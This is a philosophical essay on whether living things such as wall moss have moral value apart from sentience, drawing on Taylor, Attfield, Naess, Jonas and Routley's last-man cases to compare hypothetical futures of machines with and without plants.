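But a sentientist can accept nearly all of this. Singer agrees that humans evolved like everything else and depend on ecosystems, and he has argued against human superiority for decades. A cautious sentientist will even grant that moss has a good of its own. Sentientists still don't have to care about moss, because they draw the line between sentient beings and everything else, with crows and pigs on the same side as humans. Taylor needs to show that preferring sentient beings is also a prejudice. He could say that feeling, like reasoning, is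 a merit in the lives of animals but the wrong standard for judging a plant. The sentientist will reply that feeling isn't a merit at all, because without it nothing can matter to a being.

Taylor presented the biocentric outlook as a picture of the world that is coherent and consistent with known science, and that rational, well-informed people with a developed awareness of reality could accept. Anyone who accepts it will find that respect is the only fitting attitude toward living things. He wrote that nobody can establish the outlook by induction or deduction, partly because some of its beliefs cannot be tested empirically. When the critic Gene Spitler objected that nobody could adopt the outlook, Taylor replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) that doing so was both possible and reasonable.

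He also pointed out that respect for persons has the same structure. People see one another as centers of autonomous choice, and this makes it fitting to treat each person as an end. That conclusion doesn't follow logically, because someone could admit that others make choices and deny that their choices matter. Sentientists take a similar step from the fact that a dog is in pain to the claim that its pain should count. If relying on such a step refuted biocentrism, it would refute every other account of moral standing as well.

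This is a good reply to anyone who demands a proof, but it doesn't make the views equally well supported. Nearly everyone who has been in pain already accepts that pain matters, and far fewer people believe that the withering of moss does. Taylor's argument makes respect for moss reasonable, but he held that every moral agent ought to respect nature, whatever their feelings about it. His method can't establish that, because an outlook on which moss has no worth can be just as coherent and just as faithful to biology, so indifference to moss is reasonable too.

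### The duties of respect

In *Respect for Nature* (1986, reissued in 2011), Taylor turned the attitude of respect into four duties toward wild organisms. These duties bind only moral agents, so a lion does no wrong by killing an antelope.

- *Nonmaleficence* is the duty not to harm any organism that has a good of its own.
- *Noninterference* is the duty to leave organisms free and to let natural ecosystems run their course, even when a person would like to help one creature against another.
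- *Fidelity* is the duty not to betray the trust of wild animals, as hunters and anglers do with traps and baited hooks.
- *Restitutive justice* is the duty to make amends to organisms after wronging them.

Taylor made no claim that plants and animals have moral rights. He thought that people could owe them these duties without that.

The duties in Taylor's ethics can conflict with human needs, and he added principles for settling the conflicts. *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, a set of course notes, gives two examples. Killing elephants to make piano keys from their tusks is always wrong, because it treats them as mere instruments. Eating is different, since people have to eat something. A carrot has the same inherent worth as a cow, but respect for nature still requires a vegetarian diet, because growing crops to feed animals we then eat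 takes much more land than eating the crops ourselves, and the land saved could be shared with other organisms.

The homeowner's moss arrived as a spore, and nobody bred or planted it, so it is probably wild enough for Taylor's duties to apply. Scraping it off breaks the duty of nonmaleficence, and disliking its appearance is a poor excuse. If the moss were loosening bricks above a doorway, she could remove it, but she might then owe some restitution, such as leaving another part of the wall alone. The duty of fidelity doesn't apply because moss can't be deceived.

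Taylor would find that the unconscious machine world lacks organisms to which moral agents can owe respect. He may not be able to call their absence a loss, because the duties he describes concern how agents treat organisms that exist. If a world never had any moss, for example, no one there has treated moss badly.

### Flourishing as a value to be promoted

Taylor's 1981 essay left open whether duties to nature should require us to bring about the best results. Most of the duties he later set out do not, and Peped classifies his theory as deontological, meaning that it judges acts by duties and not only by their consequences. Robin Attfield, a philosopher at Cardiff University, has defended a consequentialist form of biocentrism. He holds that states of living things, such as health and flourishing, have intrinsic value, and that there is always a reason to protect or promote states that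 have it.

Attfield's argument for including plants is close to Goodpaster's. Much of what is good for people and animals, health above all, doesn't depend entirely on feeling. If a person's health has value even when she isn't aware of it, he sees no reason to ignore health in a tree. He also thinks a creature's flourishing can be desirable without being admirable, so even a drab moss can qualify. Here he disagrees with Tom Regan, who held that a thing with inherent value calls for admiring respect.

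Individual lives remain central to this view, and Attfield suggests valuing ecosystems for the flourishing lives they make possible. Some philosophers infer that ecosystems must be the primary bearers of value because every organism depends on one. Attfield replies that passengers in a lifeboat depend on the boat but do not get their value from it.

When the homeowner scrapes moss off the wall, she ends a small amount of flourishing. Attfield does not think all creatures have equal significance, so the homeowner's pleasure in a clean wall might outweigh that loss. In the simplest version of a view like his, only the overall result matters, so she would have made the world slightly better if a larger and healthier growth of moss soon filled the bare patch. Taylor would say she had still wronged the first cushion of moss, which gained nothing from its successors.

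On the view that we should promote flourishing, the unconscious machine world is worse for lacking the flourishing of every organism that might have lived there, and the machine world with plants is better by the amount its plants flourish. But if flourishing adds up, planets covered with vats of thriving bacteria could be better than one planet with a mixed forest. Giving each bacterium very little weight only raises the number of vats needed to outweigh the forest. A biocentrist who finds this conclusion absurd needs either a limit on how much such lives can add up to, or some value besides flourishing, such as diversity.

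### Equality in the web of life

Diversity is central to deep ecology, the movement that the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess launched in 1973. Naess contrasted "shallow" environmentalism, which is concerned with human interests, mainly in rich countries over the next few decades, with "deep" environmentalism, which is concerned with the whole planet, the distant future and every species. He advocated "biospherical egalitarianism", the view that all living things have an equal right to live and blossom. He held this view only "in principle", because any realistic way of life involves some killing.

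Naess's view sounds like Taylor's, but Naess supported it differently. Taylor began with separate organisms, each with its own good, whereas Naess thought of an organism as a knot in a net, made what it is by its relations to other things. As Katie McShane explains in *Environmental Ethics: An Overview* (2009), Naess wanted people to change their ideas about reality and knowledge as well as their ethics, and to rethink their economies and political institutions. Deep ecologists also value decentralization and favor a substantially smaller human population for the sake of other species.

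Deep ecologists base their account of motivation on what Naess called self-realization. As a person matures, she identifies with more and more of the living world, until damage to it seems to her like damage to herself. A homeowner who had reached this point wouldn't need to be told she had a duty to the moss, because she would be no more inclined to scrape it off than to scrape her own skin.

The philosopher Val Plumwood, whose essay Attfield also reprinted, objected that this merges the self with nature when people need to recognize nature as distinct from themselves. The moss needs damp and shade whether or not the homeowner does. If she protects it as part of herself, she is acting from an enlarged egoism. The historian Ramachandra Guha complained, more practically, that American deep ecologists cared about preserving species and paid too little attention to poor people in the Third World.

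Plumwood's objection is especially damaging where no people are left. In the unconscious machine world there is nobody whose self could grow to include the moss, so self-realization of this kind cannot explain what has been lost. A follower of Naess must appeal instead to the right to live and blossom, or to the value of a rich and varied web of life. Either principle implies that something valuable has been lost. The machines may be connected to one another in countless ways, but the web of different living forms is gone. Plants kept alive in separate sealed containers would not restore it, so in that case a follower of Naess sides with the ecocentrists against Taylor.

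### Respect for individuals or value to be increased

Anyone using biocentrism to judge the future has to decide how people should respond to living things. Owe and colleagues note that intrinsic value may be a reason to increase something or a reason to respect it. They also distinguish valuing an object, such as a forest, from valuing a state of affairs, such as the forest's flourishing. Taylor attributes inherent worth to the organism and thinks we should mainly respect it, while Attfield attributes intrinsic value to the organism's flourishing and thinks we should increase it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division in theories of moral status in general. Utilitarians include a being's welfare when calculating what would be best overall, while others hold that there are reasons to act for the being's sake that may conflict with the result of that calculation.

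Suppose the homeowner learns that if she scrapes off this cushion of moss, three will grow in its place. If we should increase flourishing, she has a reason to scrape it off, but if we should respect each living thing, the three new cushions don't make up for destroying this one. Few people have firm intuitions about moss, but most would refuse to kill a healthy dog to make room for three others, which suggests they think we owe dogs respect. Plants seem different, since a gardener who is fond of her seedlings will pull up half of them so the rest grow better, and hardly anyone thinks she has wronged the ones she pulled. This is some evidence that, if the good of plants matters at all, it matters as something to be increased. A biocentrist could therefore combine the views, holding that we owe respect to people and dogs but should promote the flourishing of moss.

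The choice determines how easily a biocentrist can rank the machine world with plants above the unconscious machine world. Someone who wants to increase flourishing can easily rank them, but must accept that one moss can replace another and answer the objection about vats of bacteria. Someone who believes we should respect each living thing avoids both problems and can say that any moral agent who destroyed the plants would be doing wrong, but it is harder for her to say that a world without plants is worse. Taylor did hold that the realization of an organism's good has intrinsic value, but he meant that agents should pursue it for the sake of that organism, and they can't do anything for the sake of a moss that never existed. Taylor's account of each organism's worth therefore doesn't justify comparing worlds by adding up organisms, which needs a premise like Attfield's.

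## Deciding whether life already includes concern or experience

Taylor and Attfield argue that the moss on the wall matters even if it feels nothing. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that just by being alive, every organism, including moss, is concerned with its own existence and has at least a trace of inner life. If he was right, the machine world with plants contains experience, and sentientists have misjudged it by their own standards.

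Jonas claims both that things go well or badly for an organism by a standard that comes from the organism itself, and that the organism feels this. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and the first is much easier to defend.

### Metabolism and need

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas starts from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, moss stays the same moss by replacing its matter, as it takes in water, minerals and carbon dioxide and builds them into new tissue. It doesn't depend on any particular batch of matter, but it would die if the exchange stopped. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux explain in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (2020) that he concluded an organism must continually maintain its existence through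 its own activity, and is always close to ceasing to exist.

On Jonas's account, an organism needs a world because it has to find new matter outside itself, and it must be sensitive to whatever in that world can help it. It is also directed at the future, because each need concerns something it has yet to get. He thought such a being must have an inner side, which he described as "felt selfhood, however faint its voice".

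The word "felt" is the doubtful part. Jonas believed that people recognize the inner side of other organisms because they are alive themselves. *The Most Inescapable Perspective* (Dieci, 2025) quotes him as writing that there is no organism without purposes, no purpose without inwardness, and that only life can know life. In a late essay, translated into Czech as *Evoluce a svoboda*, Jonas adds that scientific biology keeps to outward physical facts and so has to ignore this inner dimension. If that is true, a biologist's failure to find feeling in moss is not evidence for or against it.

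A person's own experience also gives Jonas less support than he needs, because she feels some of her vital needs and not others. She feels hunger, but she ordinarily does not feel her body keeping the calcium in her blood within narrow limits, even though she would die if this failed. Jonas could say that calcium regulation belongs to a larger organism that does feel, but then he needs a separate reason to think that the whole moss feels.

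Jonas's comparison of plants and animals makes such a reason harder to find. A hunting animal has to cross a gap between wanting its prey and eating it. According to Jonas, perception lets the animal detect distant prey, desire sustains the pursuit, and movement closes the gap. A plant is more closely integrated into its surroundings, so its gap is much smaller. This is a good explanation of why animals would need emotions, but it also suggests that moss would have little use for them.

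### Why a torpedo has no purposes

Singer compared plants to guided missiles, and Jonas answered a similar comparison from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener and other founders of the field had called a torpedo that homes in on a ship purposeful. Jonas replied that a torpedo serves a purpose without having one. It uses signals from the ship to correct its course, but it needs nothing and gains nothing by hitting the ship. A machine also continues to exist when it is idle, while an organism must keep functioning to exist.

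Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, describes a related distinction that Jonas drew between a clock and a court of law, both of which people make for a purpose. The clock's purpose is its maker's, since nothing in the clock cares what time it is. But a court's judges pursue justice themselves, so justice is the court's own purpose as well as the one it was made to serve. On this test, the machines in the unconscious machine world are like clocks whose makers have died, unless they have acquired purposes of their own.

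The contrast between running machines and living things is less sharp than Jonas thought. Many wall mosses can dry out until their metabolism practically stops, then revive when it rains. Jonas might say that the dry moss has only paused its metabolism and must resume it before too much damage builds up. But damage also builds up in a stored torpedo as it rusts. The relevant difference is that the moss, unlike the torpedo, repairs itself once it is wet.

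### From self-affirmation to a duty

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984, Jonas tried to turn this account of life into an ethics. Tiarsmith's reconstruction has roughly four steps.

1. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself.
3. When something good in itself comes under a person's power, she acquires a duty to preserve it.
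4. Modern technology has put the future of humanity, and of much other life, under human power.

Jonas concluded that people must not endanger the conditions humanity needs to continue indefinitely on Earth. He gave humanity priority because humans choose their own purposes and are the only beings known to be capable of responsibility. But he also wrote that humans now held the whole biosphere in trust, and that they should stop killing the great whales even if this required some sacrifice.

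The difference between "ought to exist" and "ought to preserve" is useful for comparing futures. If an unforeseeable comet killed everyone, nobody would have failed in a duty, but Jonas could still say that something that ought to exist was missing. Tiarsmith considers this a defect, because ethics is about what people should do, but it is an advantage for the present question. If the capacity to have purposes really is good in itself, Jonas can explain why a world that never had any moss is worse for it, which Taylor had trouble doing.

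Jonas supported that premise by arguing that life affirms itself. An organism treats its existence as worth maintaining when it feeds and avoids danger, and he took this to show that its existence is valuable. But this behavior shows at most that existing is good for the organism. Similarly, a football fan's cheering shows that she wants her team to win, but it gives a neutral spectator no reason to think that it ought to.

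He also argued that denying the value of purpose is paradoxical. Someone who thinks it would be better to be free of all purposes, as he took the doctrine of nirvana to teach, makes that freedom her purpose. This is odd but not contradictory. Someone must be awake to take a sleeping pill, but she can take it without thinking that being awake is good in itself.

Many philosophers would object that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Jonas answered that this objection assumes a picture of nature from which value has already been removed. According to Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas thought the derivation was possible only with the help of metaphysics. Tiarsmith replies that adding purposes to the picture doesn't help, because the capacity for purpose makes both good and evil actions possible, so it may have only instrumental value. This reply is unconvincing,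 because health also makes both good and evil actions possible, and plenty of people still think health is good for its own sake. A better objection is that wanting something to continue doesn't make it right that it should continue.

Even if Jonas was right, it isn't obvious that he would see much value in a planet of unfeeling plants. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux emphasize that he wanted to preserve life's capacity to develop further, not only its survival. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, goes further and reads him as holding that the good in itself is nature's drive toward conscious life. In the machine world with plants, the plants have no prospect of evolving into animals that feel, so on Young's reading their existence would preserve little of what Jonas valued. But other passages suggest that every living thing has purposes that are good in themselves, and if that is right, the plants make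 that world better.

### Norms from self-production

Later writers have tried to keep Jonas's insight about need while relying less on metaphysics. They use the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson, 2022) explains their definition with the example of a cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce its membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions they need. The network of reactions thus keeps regenerating itself and separates itself from its surroundings.

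Maturana and Varela thought that any physical system organized in this way is alive. Critics pointed out that chemists can make tiny bubbles whose membranes help to produce more membrane. These bubbles maintain themselves, but they have no internal metabolism and don't regulate their interactions with their surroundings. In 2005, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a condition that he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can register whether it is moving toward the point where it would fall apart, and can change its behavior accordingly. A bacterium is adaptive because it swims toward food and away from poison, while a flame takes in fuel and gives off waste but does nothing to avoid being put out.

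The derivation of norms starts from how an organism maintains itself. A bacterium consists of processes that produce one another, and most of them would eventually stop if separated from the rest, so the bacterium can continue only within certain limits. Some conditions keep it inside those limits and others push it out, and it acts differently in the two cases. Sugar is then good for it and poison is bad for it, by a standard that its own organization sets. Without adaptivity, the ability to respond differently to such conditions, the bacterium could only continue or fall apart, and nothing it did could count as a response to better or worse conditions.

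Andreas Weber and Varela made the connection with Jonas in a 2002 paper, *Life after Kant*. On this view, as Dieci describes it, there is a source of self-concern in even the simplest organisms. Thompson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, developed the idea further, using Varela's term "sense-making" for the way an organism gives its surroundings significance. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that can live on it.

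Moss needs water to keep producing itself, and this would be true even if nobody had ever wanted moss. This is probably the best available defense of the claim that moss has a good of its own. It also answers Feinberg, who likened a tree's need for water to a car's need for oil, because the standard for how a car should run comes from people who want to drive. Taylor's idea of a teleological center of life therefore no longer has to rest on an analogy with human aims.

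However, it is incomplete to judge what is good for an organism only by what sustains it. A Pacific salmon dies after it spawns, so by this standard spawning is bad for it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, avoids this result by including growth and reproduction among the things that an organism's values serve. He explains those values by natural selection as well as self-production. For example, natural selection killed animals that ate poisonous berries, and the survivors' descendants reject such berries because they taste bitter. But once reproduction counts, some of what an organism's values serve benefits only its offspring. A biocentrist who wants to help a salmon for its own sake then has to decide whether helping it swim upstream to spawn does that.

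Heylighen finds the beginnings of value in the membranes of the first cells, which let in useful molecules and kept out harmful ones. A coffee filter also lets some things through and stops others, but a cell makes its own membrane and depends on it, while the filter would stay intact even if grounds got into the coffee.

He contrasts cells with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems produce answers for people but don't produce their own parts, and he says they would stop if the electricity failed. Staff and equipment at the data center keep the power on. He concludes that the models have acquired preferences but no inherent values. This is a reasonable description of a chatbot in a data center, but it doesn't settle the case of the unconscious machine world, where machines do the mining, building and repairing and no human staff keep them supplied.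 To call those machines lifeless, one would have to identify some further difference between maintaining a civilization and producing oneself.

### How the test futures change

How we evaluate the five futures depends heavily on whether an organism's norms involve feeling. Life might be sufficient for experience. It might supply norms but have no special connection with experience. Or it might be necessary for experience but not sufficient, in which case moss has norms but no feelings, and nothing lifeless has feelings.

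| Relation of life to experience | Is there experience in the machine world with plants? | Is the conscious machine world possible? | Does a sentientist prefer the plants to the unconscious machines alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for experience | Yes | Yes, unless life is also necessary | Only if the plants' experiences are good on balance |
| Norms only | No | Possibly | No |
| Necessary but not enough | No | Only if the machines are alive | No |

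The plants are useful to nobody, so the last column concerns what matters for its own sake. In all three cases, the barren world is empty and a biocentrist like Attfield prefers the world with plants.

### If all living things feel

In 1892 the German biologist Ernst Haeckel gave the name "biopsychism" to the view that all organisms feel. Thompson asks whether the autopoietic account of life supports this view. Organisms create values and act on them, and feeling partly consists of finding something pleasant or unpleasant, so one might infer that whenever something has value for an organism, the organism has some feeling of that value.

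Thompson thinks a plausible case can be made along these lines, but that a gap remains. A bacterium can respond differently to sugar and poison without finding one pleasant and the other unpleasant. The word "sentience" makes this gap easy to miss. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* points out that some researchers use it for mere responsiveness and others for consciousness that feels good or bad. Showing that a plant is "sentient" in the first sense doesn't challenge sentientism. But Thompson also finds the case for restricting feeling to animals inconclusive, so it isn't an established fact that the plants in a forest feel nothing.

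Critics of this approach, including Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward, say that words like "concern" and "desire" project human experience onto cells. Dieci accepts that the language is anthropomorphic but defends it. He quotes a standard cell biology textbook in which an immune cell makes a "choice" between two forms of antibody, and argues that such language reflects something real about living things that people understand from being alive themselves. The textbook's wording is weak evidence that cells feel anything, since programmers also say that a program is waiting for input without meaning that it experiences the wait. Biologists may find it hard to describe cells without talking of purposes, but that supports the claim that cells have norms, not that they have experiences.

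If biopsychism is nevertheless true, the machine world with plants contains experience, and Bostrom's phrase about nobody being there to benefit no longer fits it. Sentientists would have to count the loss of forests, and even of microbes, as a loss to the organisms themselves. If these organisms' feelings are good or bad rather than neutral, sentientists and biocentrists would then agree about which organisms have moral standing.

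A sentientist and a biocentrist might still disagree about which world is better. Most seedlings die soon after they sprout. If drying out feels bad to a seedling, a forest could contain far more bad experience than good, in which case a sentientist would have to rank the machine world with plants below the barren world. A biocentrist could go on valuing the trees that grew. So a small chance that plants feel doesn't alone give a sentientist reason to want more of them. She would also need some idea of whether their lives feel good or bad, and nobody knows how to find that out.

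Biopsychism brings the two views closer on whether plants count, but they still disagree about what makes a plant's life go well. Imagine a mutation that removed all feeling from a species of oak but left its growth, health and acorns unchanged. A sentientist would say that everything of value in the oaks' lives had gone. A biocentrist might regret the loss of feeling but would say that most of the oaks' good remained. The sentientist would also have no principled objection to replacing dim experiences in moss with much richer ones in machines.

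In *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience*, Thompson describes a stronger form of biopsychism, which holds that all and only living systems are sentient. If so, the conscious machine world couldn't exist unless the machines were alive. His 2022 paper sets the "only" aside and considers just whether every organism feels, which leaves open the possibility that machines could feel too.

### If life gives norms without feeling

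A bacterium may have a standard of its own and feel nothing. If so, biocentrists and sentientists still disagree, but the biocentrist's position is stronger than before. Sentientists usually argue from the premise that things can matter to a being only if it has experiences. Someone who accepts the account of norms can reply that sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium's own activity makes it matter and the bacterium acts on the difference.

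A sentientist will say that this changes the meaning of "matter". When something matters to a dog, the dog minds how it turns out, whereas sugar matters to a bacterium in the sense that it helps the bacterium survive and the bacterium responds to it. Ladak's question then becomes why anyone should weigh interests that the entity doesn't mind about. The theory of autopoiesis explains why water is good for moss, which a cautious sentientist had already granted, but it doesn't answer that question.

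In this case the earlier verdicts still hold, including the sentientist's verdict that the unconscious machine world and the machine world with plants are equal in value. The conscious machine world also remains possible, since nothing about norms in cells prevents experience from arising in something that isn't alive.

### If experience requires life

Some researchers think that only living things can have experiences. Heylighen holds a version of this view. He argues that a feeling is the experience of something as affecting one's own life for better or worse, so a system with no life to lose has nothing to have feelings about. He thinks putting a language model in a robot wouldn't be enough, because a robot's hard, largely inert body lacks the constant vulnerability of a metabolism. He doesn't insist that the system be biological, but he thinks nobody can yet build an artificial one that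 is complex enough.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a more ambitious version. They imagine having one power plug for either an AI that says it is conscious and begs to continue or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks. They would unplug the AI, because they think experience requires a living, self-producing body. Nearly everyone would save the baby, but not necessarily for that reason, since a baby of that age can probably feel and has parents and a future. Replacing the incubator with a heated tank of algae would test the value of life much better, and the choice would be much less obvious.

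Bekkers and Ciaunica's argument also depends on distinguishing two senses of experience. The first is the familiar one, in which there is something it is like to taste wine. The second is undergoing the process of life, as an anesthetized patient undergoes the loss of a toe. They call the second kind fundamental and identify consciousness with it, so in their sense moss is conscious and no ordinary computer is. But sentientists are asking about the first kind. Bekkers and Ciaunica reply that if a machine had the first kind without the second, its experience would be so unlike human experience that it would need another name. Yet if that machine were in agony, using another name would not make it any better off.

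If life is necessary for experience, however, lifeless machines can't inherit consciousness from humanity, as Faggella wants them to. Even machines that seemed conscious would experience nothing. Sentientists would then agree with biocentrists that any future without organisms would be empty of value, or at least of beings that matter.

Being necessary for something valuable doesn't by itself make moss valuable for its own sake, any more than it does oxygen. A sentientist would want to keep living things in the world because some of them feel, and would want to keep plants because animals eat them. If the animals were gone for good, the sentientist would see no further reason to protect the forests, but a biocentrist would, because most of the beings that biocentrists care about would still be alive.

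How much of this holds depends on what "life" has to mean. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, review several theories that tie consciousness to features of living systems, such as metabolism or activity in continuous time that can't be paused without disturbing it. They suggest that the important feature may be more general. Using work by David Krakauer and colleagues, they describe an individual as a system, made of any material, that maintains itself by carrying information from its past into its future. Their proposal is speculative, and they say that a system could be sensitive to its own history without having a point of view. But if the proposal is correct, a machine without cells or metabolism could meet the condition that life was supposed to meet, and the conscious machine world would again be possible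 without organisms.

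## Testing the value of life in worlds without observers

Philosophers who want to know whether a forest matters for its own sake often imagine one that nobody will ever see, use or enjoy. If a person still thinks this forest should exist, its usefulness can't be her reason.

A thought experiment about a world without observers helps test the value of life only if it removes everything else that might explain our reaction, much as a drug trial has to rule out the placebo effect. Most of the famous cases leave in at least one other possible explanation.

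### Moore's beautiful and ugly worlds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to produce natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. He could find nothing good without some relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". G. E. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903), in a passage that *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) quotes at length. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, trees and sunsets in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No human being could ever live in or see either world. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and rational to do what one could to produce it.

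Moore called this the method of isolation. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, a person asks whether it would be good if it existed alone. To compare two things, she asks which would be better if each existed alone. Moore agreed that the beautiful world would be better if it contained people who enjoyed it, but he claimed that its beauty adds to the total value even when nobody enjoys it.

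Later in the same book, Moore wrote that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. But in his *Ethics* of 1912, he wrote that nothing seemed to be intrinsically good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In a reply to his critics in 1942, he said that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. On that view, neither the unconscious machine world nor the machine world with plants contains anything good. Moore's retreat doesn't refute his earlier judgment, but it suggests that the reaction to his two worlds is not very firm, since he devised the test and still ended close to Sidgwick's position.

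Moore's pair of worlds is also a poor test of biocentrism because it contrasts beauty with ugliness. A heap of filth would probably teem with bacteria and mold, while a world of mountains and sunsets could be beautiful without containing a single organism. Someone who only counted living things might have to prefer the filth. Moore also excluded only human observers, so his beautiful world could still contain deer that enjoy its rivers.

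### Routley's four cases

Richard Routley, who later changed his name to Richard Sylvan, made living things central to the test in a paper he gave at the 1973 World Congress of Philosophy in Bulgaria. Attfield reprinted it in the same collection as Goodpaster's article. Routley offered four counterexamples to the principle that people should be able to do what they wish, provided that they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. He called this liberal principle "basic (human) chauvinism" and believed that it lay at the core of Western ethics.

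- The *last man* has survived the collapse of the world system. He sets about killing every living thing, animal or plant, as far as he can, and the reader may suppose that he does it painlessly.
- The *last people* know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely kill every wild animal, eliminate the fish, farm all the arable land intensively, and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations.
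- The *great entrepreneur* is a last man who runs automated factories and farms. He makes cars from recyclable materials, sells them to a dummy buyer and scraps them shortly afterward, which increases gross world product.
- In the *vanishing species* case, whalers hunt the blue whale to extinction for its oil and meat. They harm no other human being, though they may upset some.

Routley thought that all of these people act wrongly and that the liberal principle permits what they do. But some of the cases isolate the value of nature better than others. The whalers share their world with other people, and whales can suffer, so a sentientist can condemn whaling too. The great entrepreneur comes closest to the unconscious machine world, because his factories keep producing goods that nobody will use. But a reader who finds him absurd may be reacting to his pointless production rather than to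 the land it covers.

Routley added the last people because someone might blame the last man only for destroying things willfully. The last people may have good reasons. They may believe they are working toward salvation, be meeting reasonable needs, or want to stay busy so that they worry less about extinction. As Lamb points out, this also introduces a comparison that the last man case lacks. The farms and quarries benefit people for a while, so a reader who still condemns the last people must think they destroy something worth more than this temporary benefit. When the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott retold the story in 1979, he had the last people act out of bitterness, which removed the comparison.

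Other writers have used simpler versions. Attfield describes a last man who chops down a tree for no good reason shortly before he dies. In *The Last Man* (2010), a blog post, the last human wants to destroy the last redwood "Just for fun", when the only other life that will outlive humanity is plants, microbes and invertebrates. This version leaves out dogs and whales, but it adds a frivolous motive and the extinction of a species, and either could affect the reader's judgment.

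### What the last man argument proves

Peterson and Sandin (2013) returned to the case forty years later in *The last man argument revisited*. Lamb concentrates on its logic and reconstructs the original argument as follows.

1. If the liberal principle is true, the last man may kill everything.
2. The last man may not kill everything.
3. So the liberal principle is false.

The argument is valid. The Australian philosopher Don Mannison accepted its first premise but was unconvinced by the second. Even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that people need some further restriction on what they may do, without establishing what the restriction is or why it holds. Routley's 1973 paper did not claim that living things have intrinsic value. According to Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, Val Routley, later known as Val Plumwood, introduced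 that idea into the discussion in 1975, and the couple then made it the distinctive feature of their new ethic.

A biocentrist who wants to use the last man thought experiment needs at least two more premises. One is that the man's act is wrong because it destroys things that are valuable for their own sake. Another is that these things are living organisms rather than species, landscapes or beautiful objects.

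One can accept that the last man acts wrongly and still deny that he destroys anything of intrinsic value. In 1973 Routley tentatively suggested forbidding acts that would harm other people if those people were placed in the environment. The last man would then be wrong to burn a forest because a visitor would have missed it, even though no visitor will come. Routley thought this suggestion inadequate, and the Routleys later described such views as a disguised belief in intrinsic value. Lamb disagrees because the forest's value would still depend on people, though only possible ones, and because the rule might protect much less than the Routleys wanted. For example, it would give the last man no reason to spare a foul-smelling bog that any visitor would be glad to see drained.

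It is even harder to show that organisms themselves have moral standing. Routley denied that his ethic implied that trees have rights, since it can be wrong to damage something that has no right against being damaged. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had similarly argued that the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but not a duty to the painting. A duty that concerns trees but is not owed to them likewise gives them no moral standing.

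In 1974 Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, applied the last man case to art. He supposed that the whole human race was certain to die the following Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. If they do, biocentrists have a problem, because people would be reacting to the destruction of paintings, which aren't alive, much as they react to the destruction of trees. John Basl's companion case of a last woman and her artifacts raises a related problem, which bears on whether machines have a good of their own.

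### The destroyer's character

Perhaps readers condemn the last man because of his character. Hill (1983), which made this approach well known, described a wealthy eccentric who bought a house surrounded by flowers and shaded by an old avocado tree, then cut it all down because he wanted more sun and less gardening. Hill proposed asking what sort of person would do this, and answered that such a person may well lack the traits on which proper humility, gratitude and an appreciation of the good in others naturally rest. Lacking these traits is a fault even if the tree has no value of its own.

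Attfield reports the usual reply that something other than vandalism must explain why it is wrong to act as a vandal. The Ethics Centre, in *thought experiment the last man on earth*, answers the explanation with a comparison to bullying. A bully's character is bad largely because of what he does to other people. If the last man is like a bully, his act must be bad for something besides himself.

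This reply doesn't work against Hill, because he traced the fault to traits that matter in dealings with people. Someone who dismembers lifelike dolls may also have something wrong with him, but we don't conclude that dolls have moral standing. A better test is the Routleys' case of an Aboriginal people who hold a place sacred and believe that their obligation to it would outlast the tribe. As Lamb notes, this case relies on sympathy with the people who value the place, whereas the last man case relies on antipathy toward the last man. But a reader might want to protect the place out of respect for the people.

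A cleaner version of the case replaces the destroyer with an asteroid that may or may not hit a forest after everyone has died. The question is which outcome the last person should hope for. She has no influence over the asteroid, so the case doesn't involve judging anyone's character. Most people who condemn the last man would probably still hope that the asteroid misses, though they would feel much less strongly about it. This suggests that the outrage in the original case was mostly about the man, and that without him people have a mild preference for the forest to survive.

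### Animals that feel, now or later

The last man kills animals as well as plants. Making the deaths painless doesn't fully rule out a sentientist explanation, since killing a happy deer deprives it of later enjoyment. The Routleys recognized this difficulty in another of their examples, about a wilderness, which they wrote would clearly count against defenders of animal liberation only if it were changed to contain no sentient individuals. Even the redwood story leaves bees and crabs alive, and some invertebrates may feel pain.

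The American philosopher Donald Scherer considered life without animals by imagining three planets that people could either preserve or destroy. In Attfield's summary, Lifeless has no organisms; Flora has organisms that photosynthesize, repair themselves and reproduce; and Fauna has organisms that can also move about and perceive. Scherer found nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying Lifeless. Attfield thinks most people would judge differently about Flora and Fauna, though he adds that not everyone agrees.

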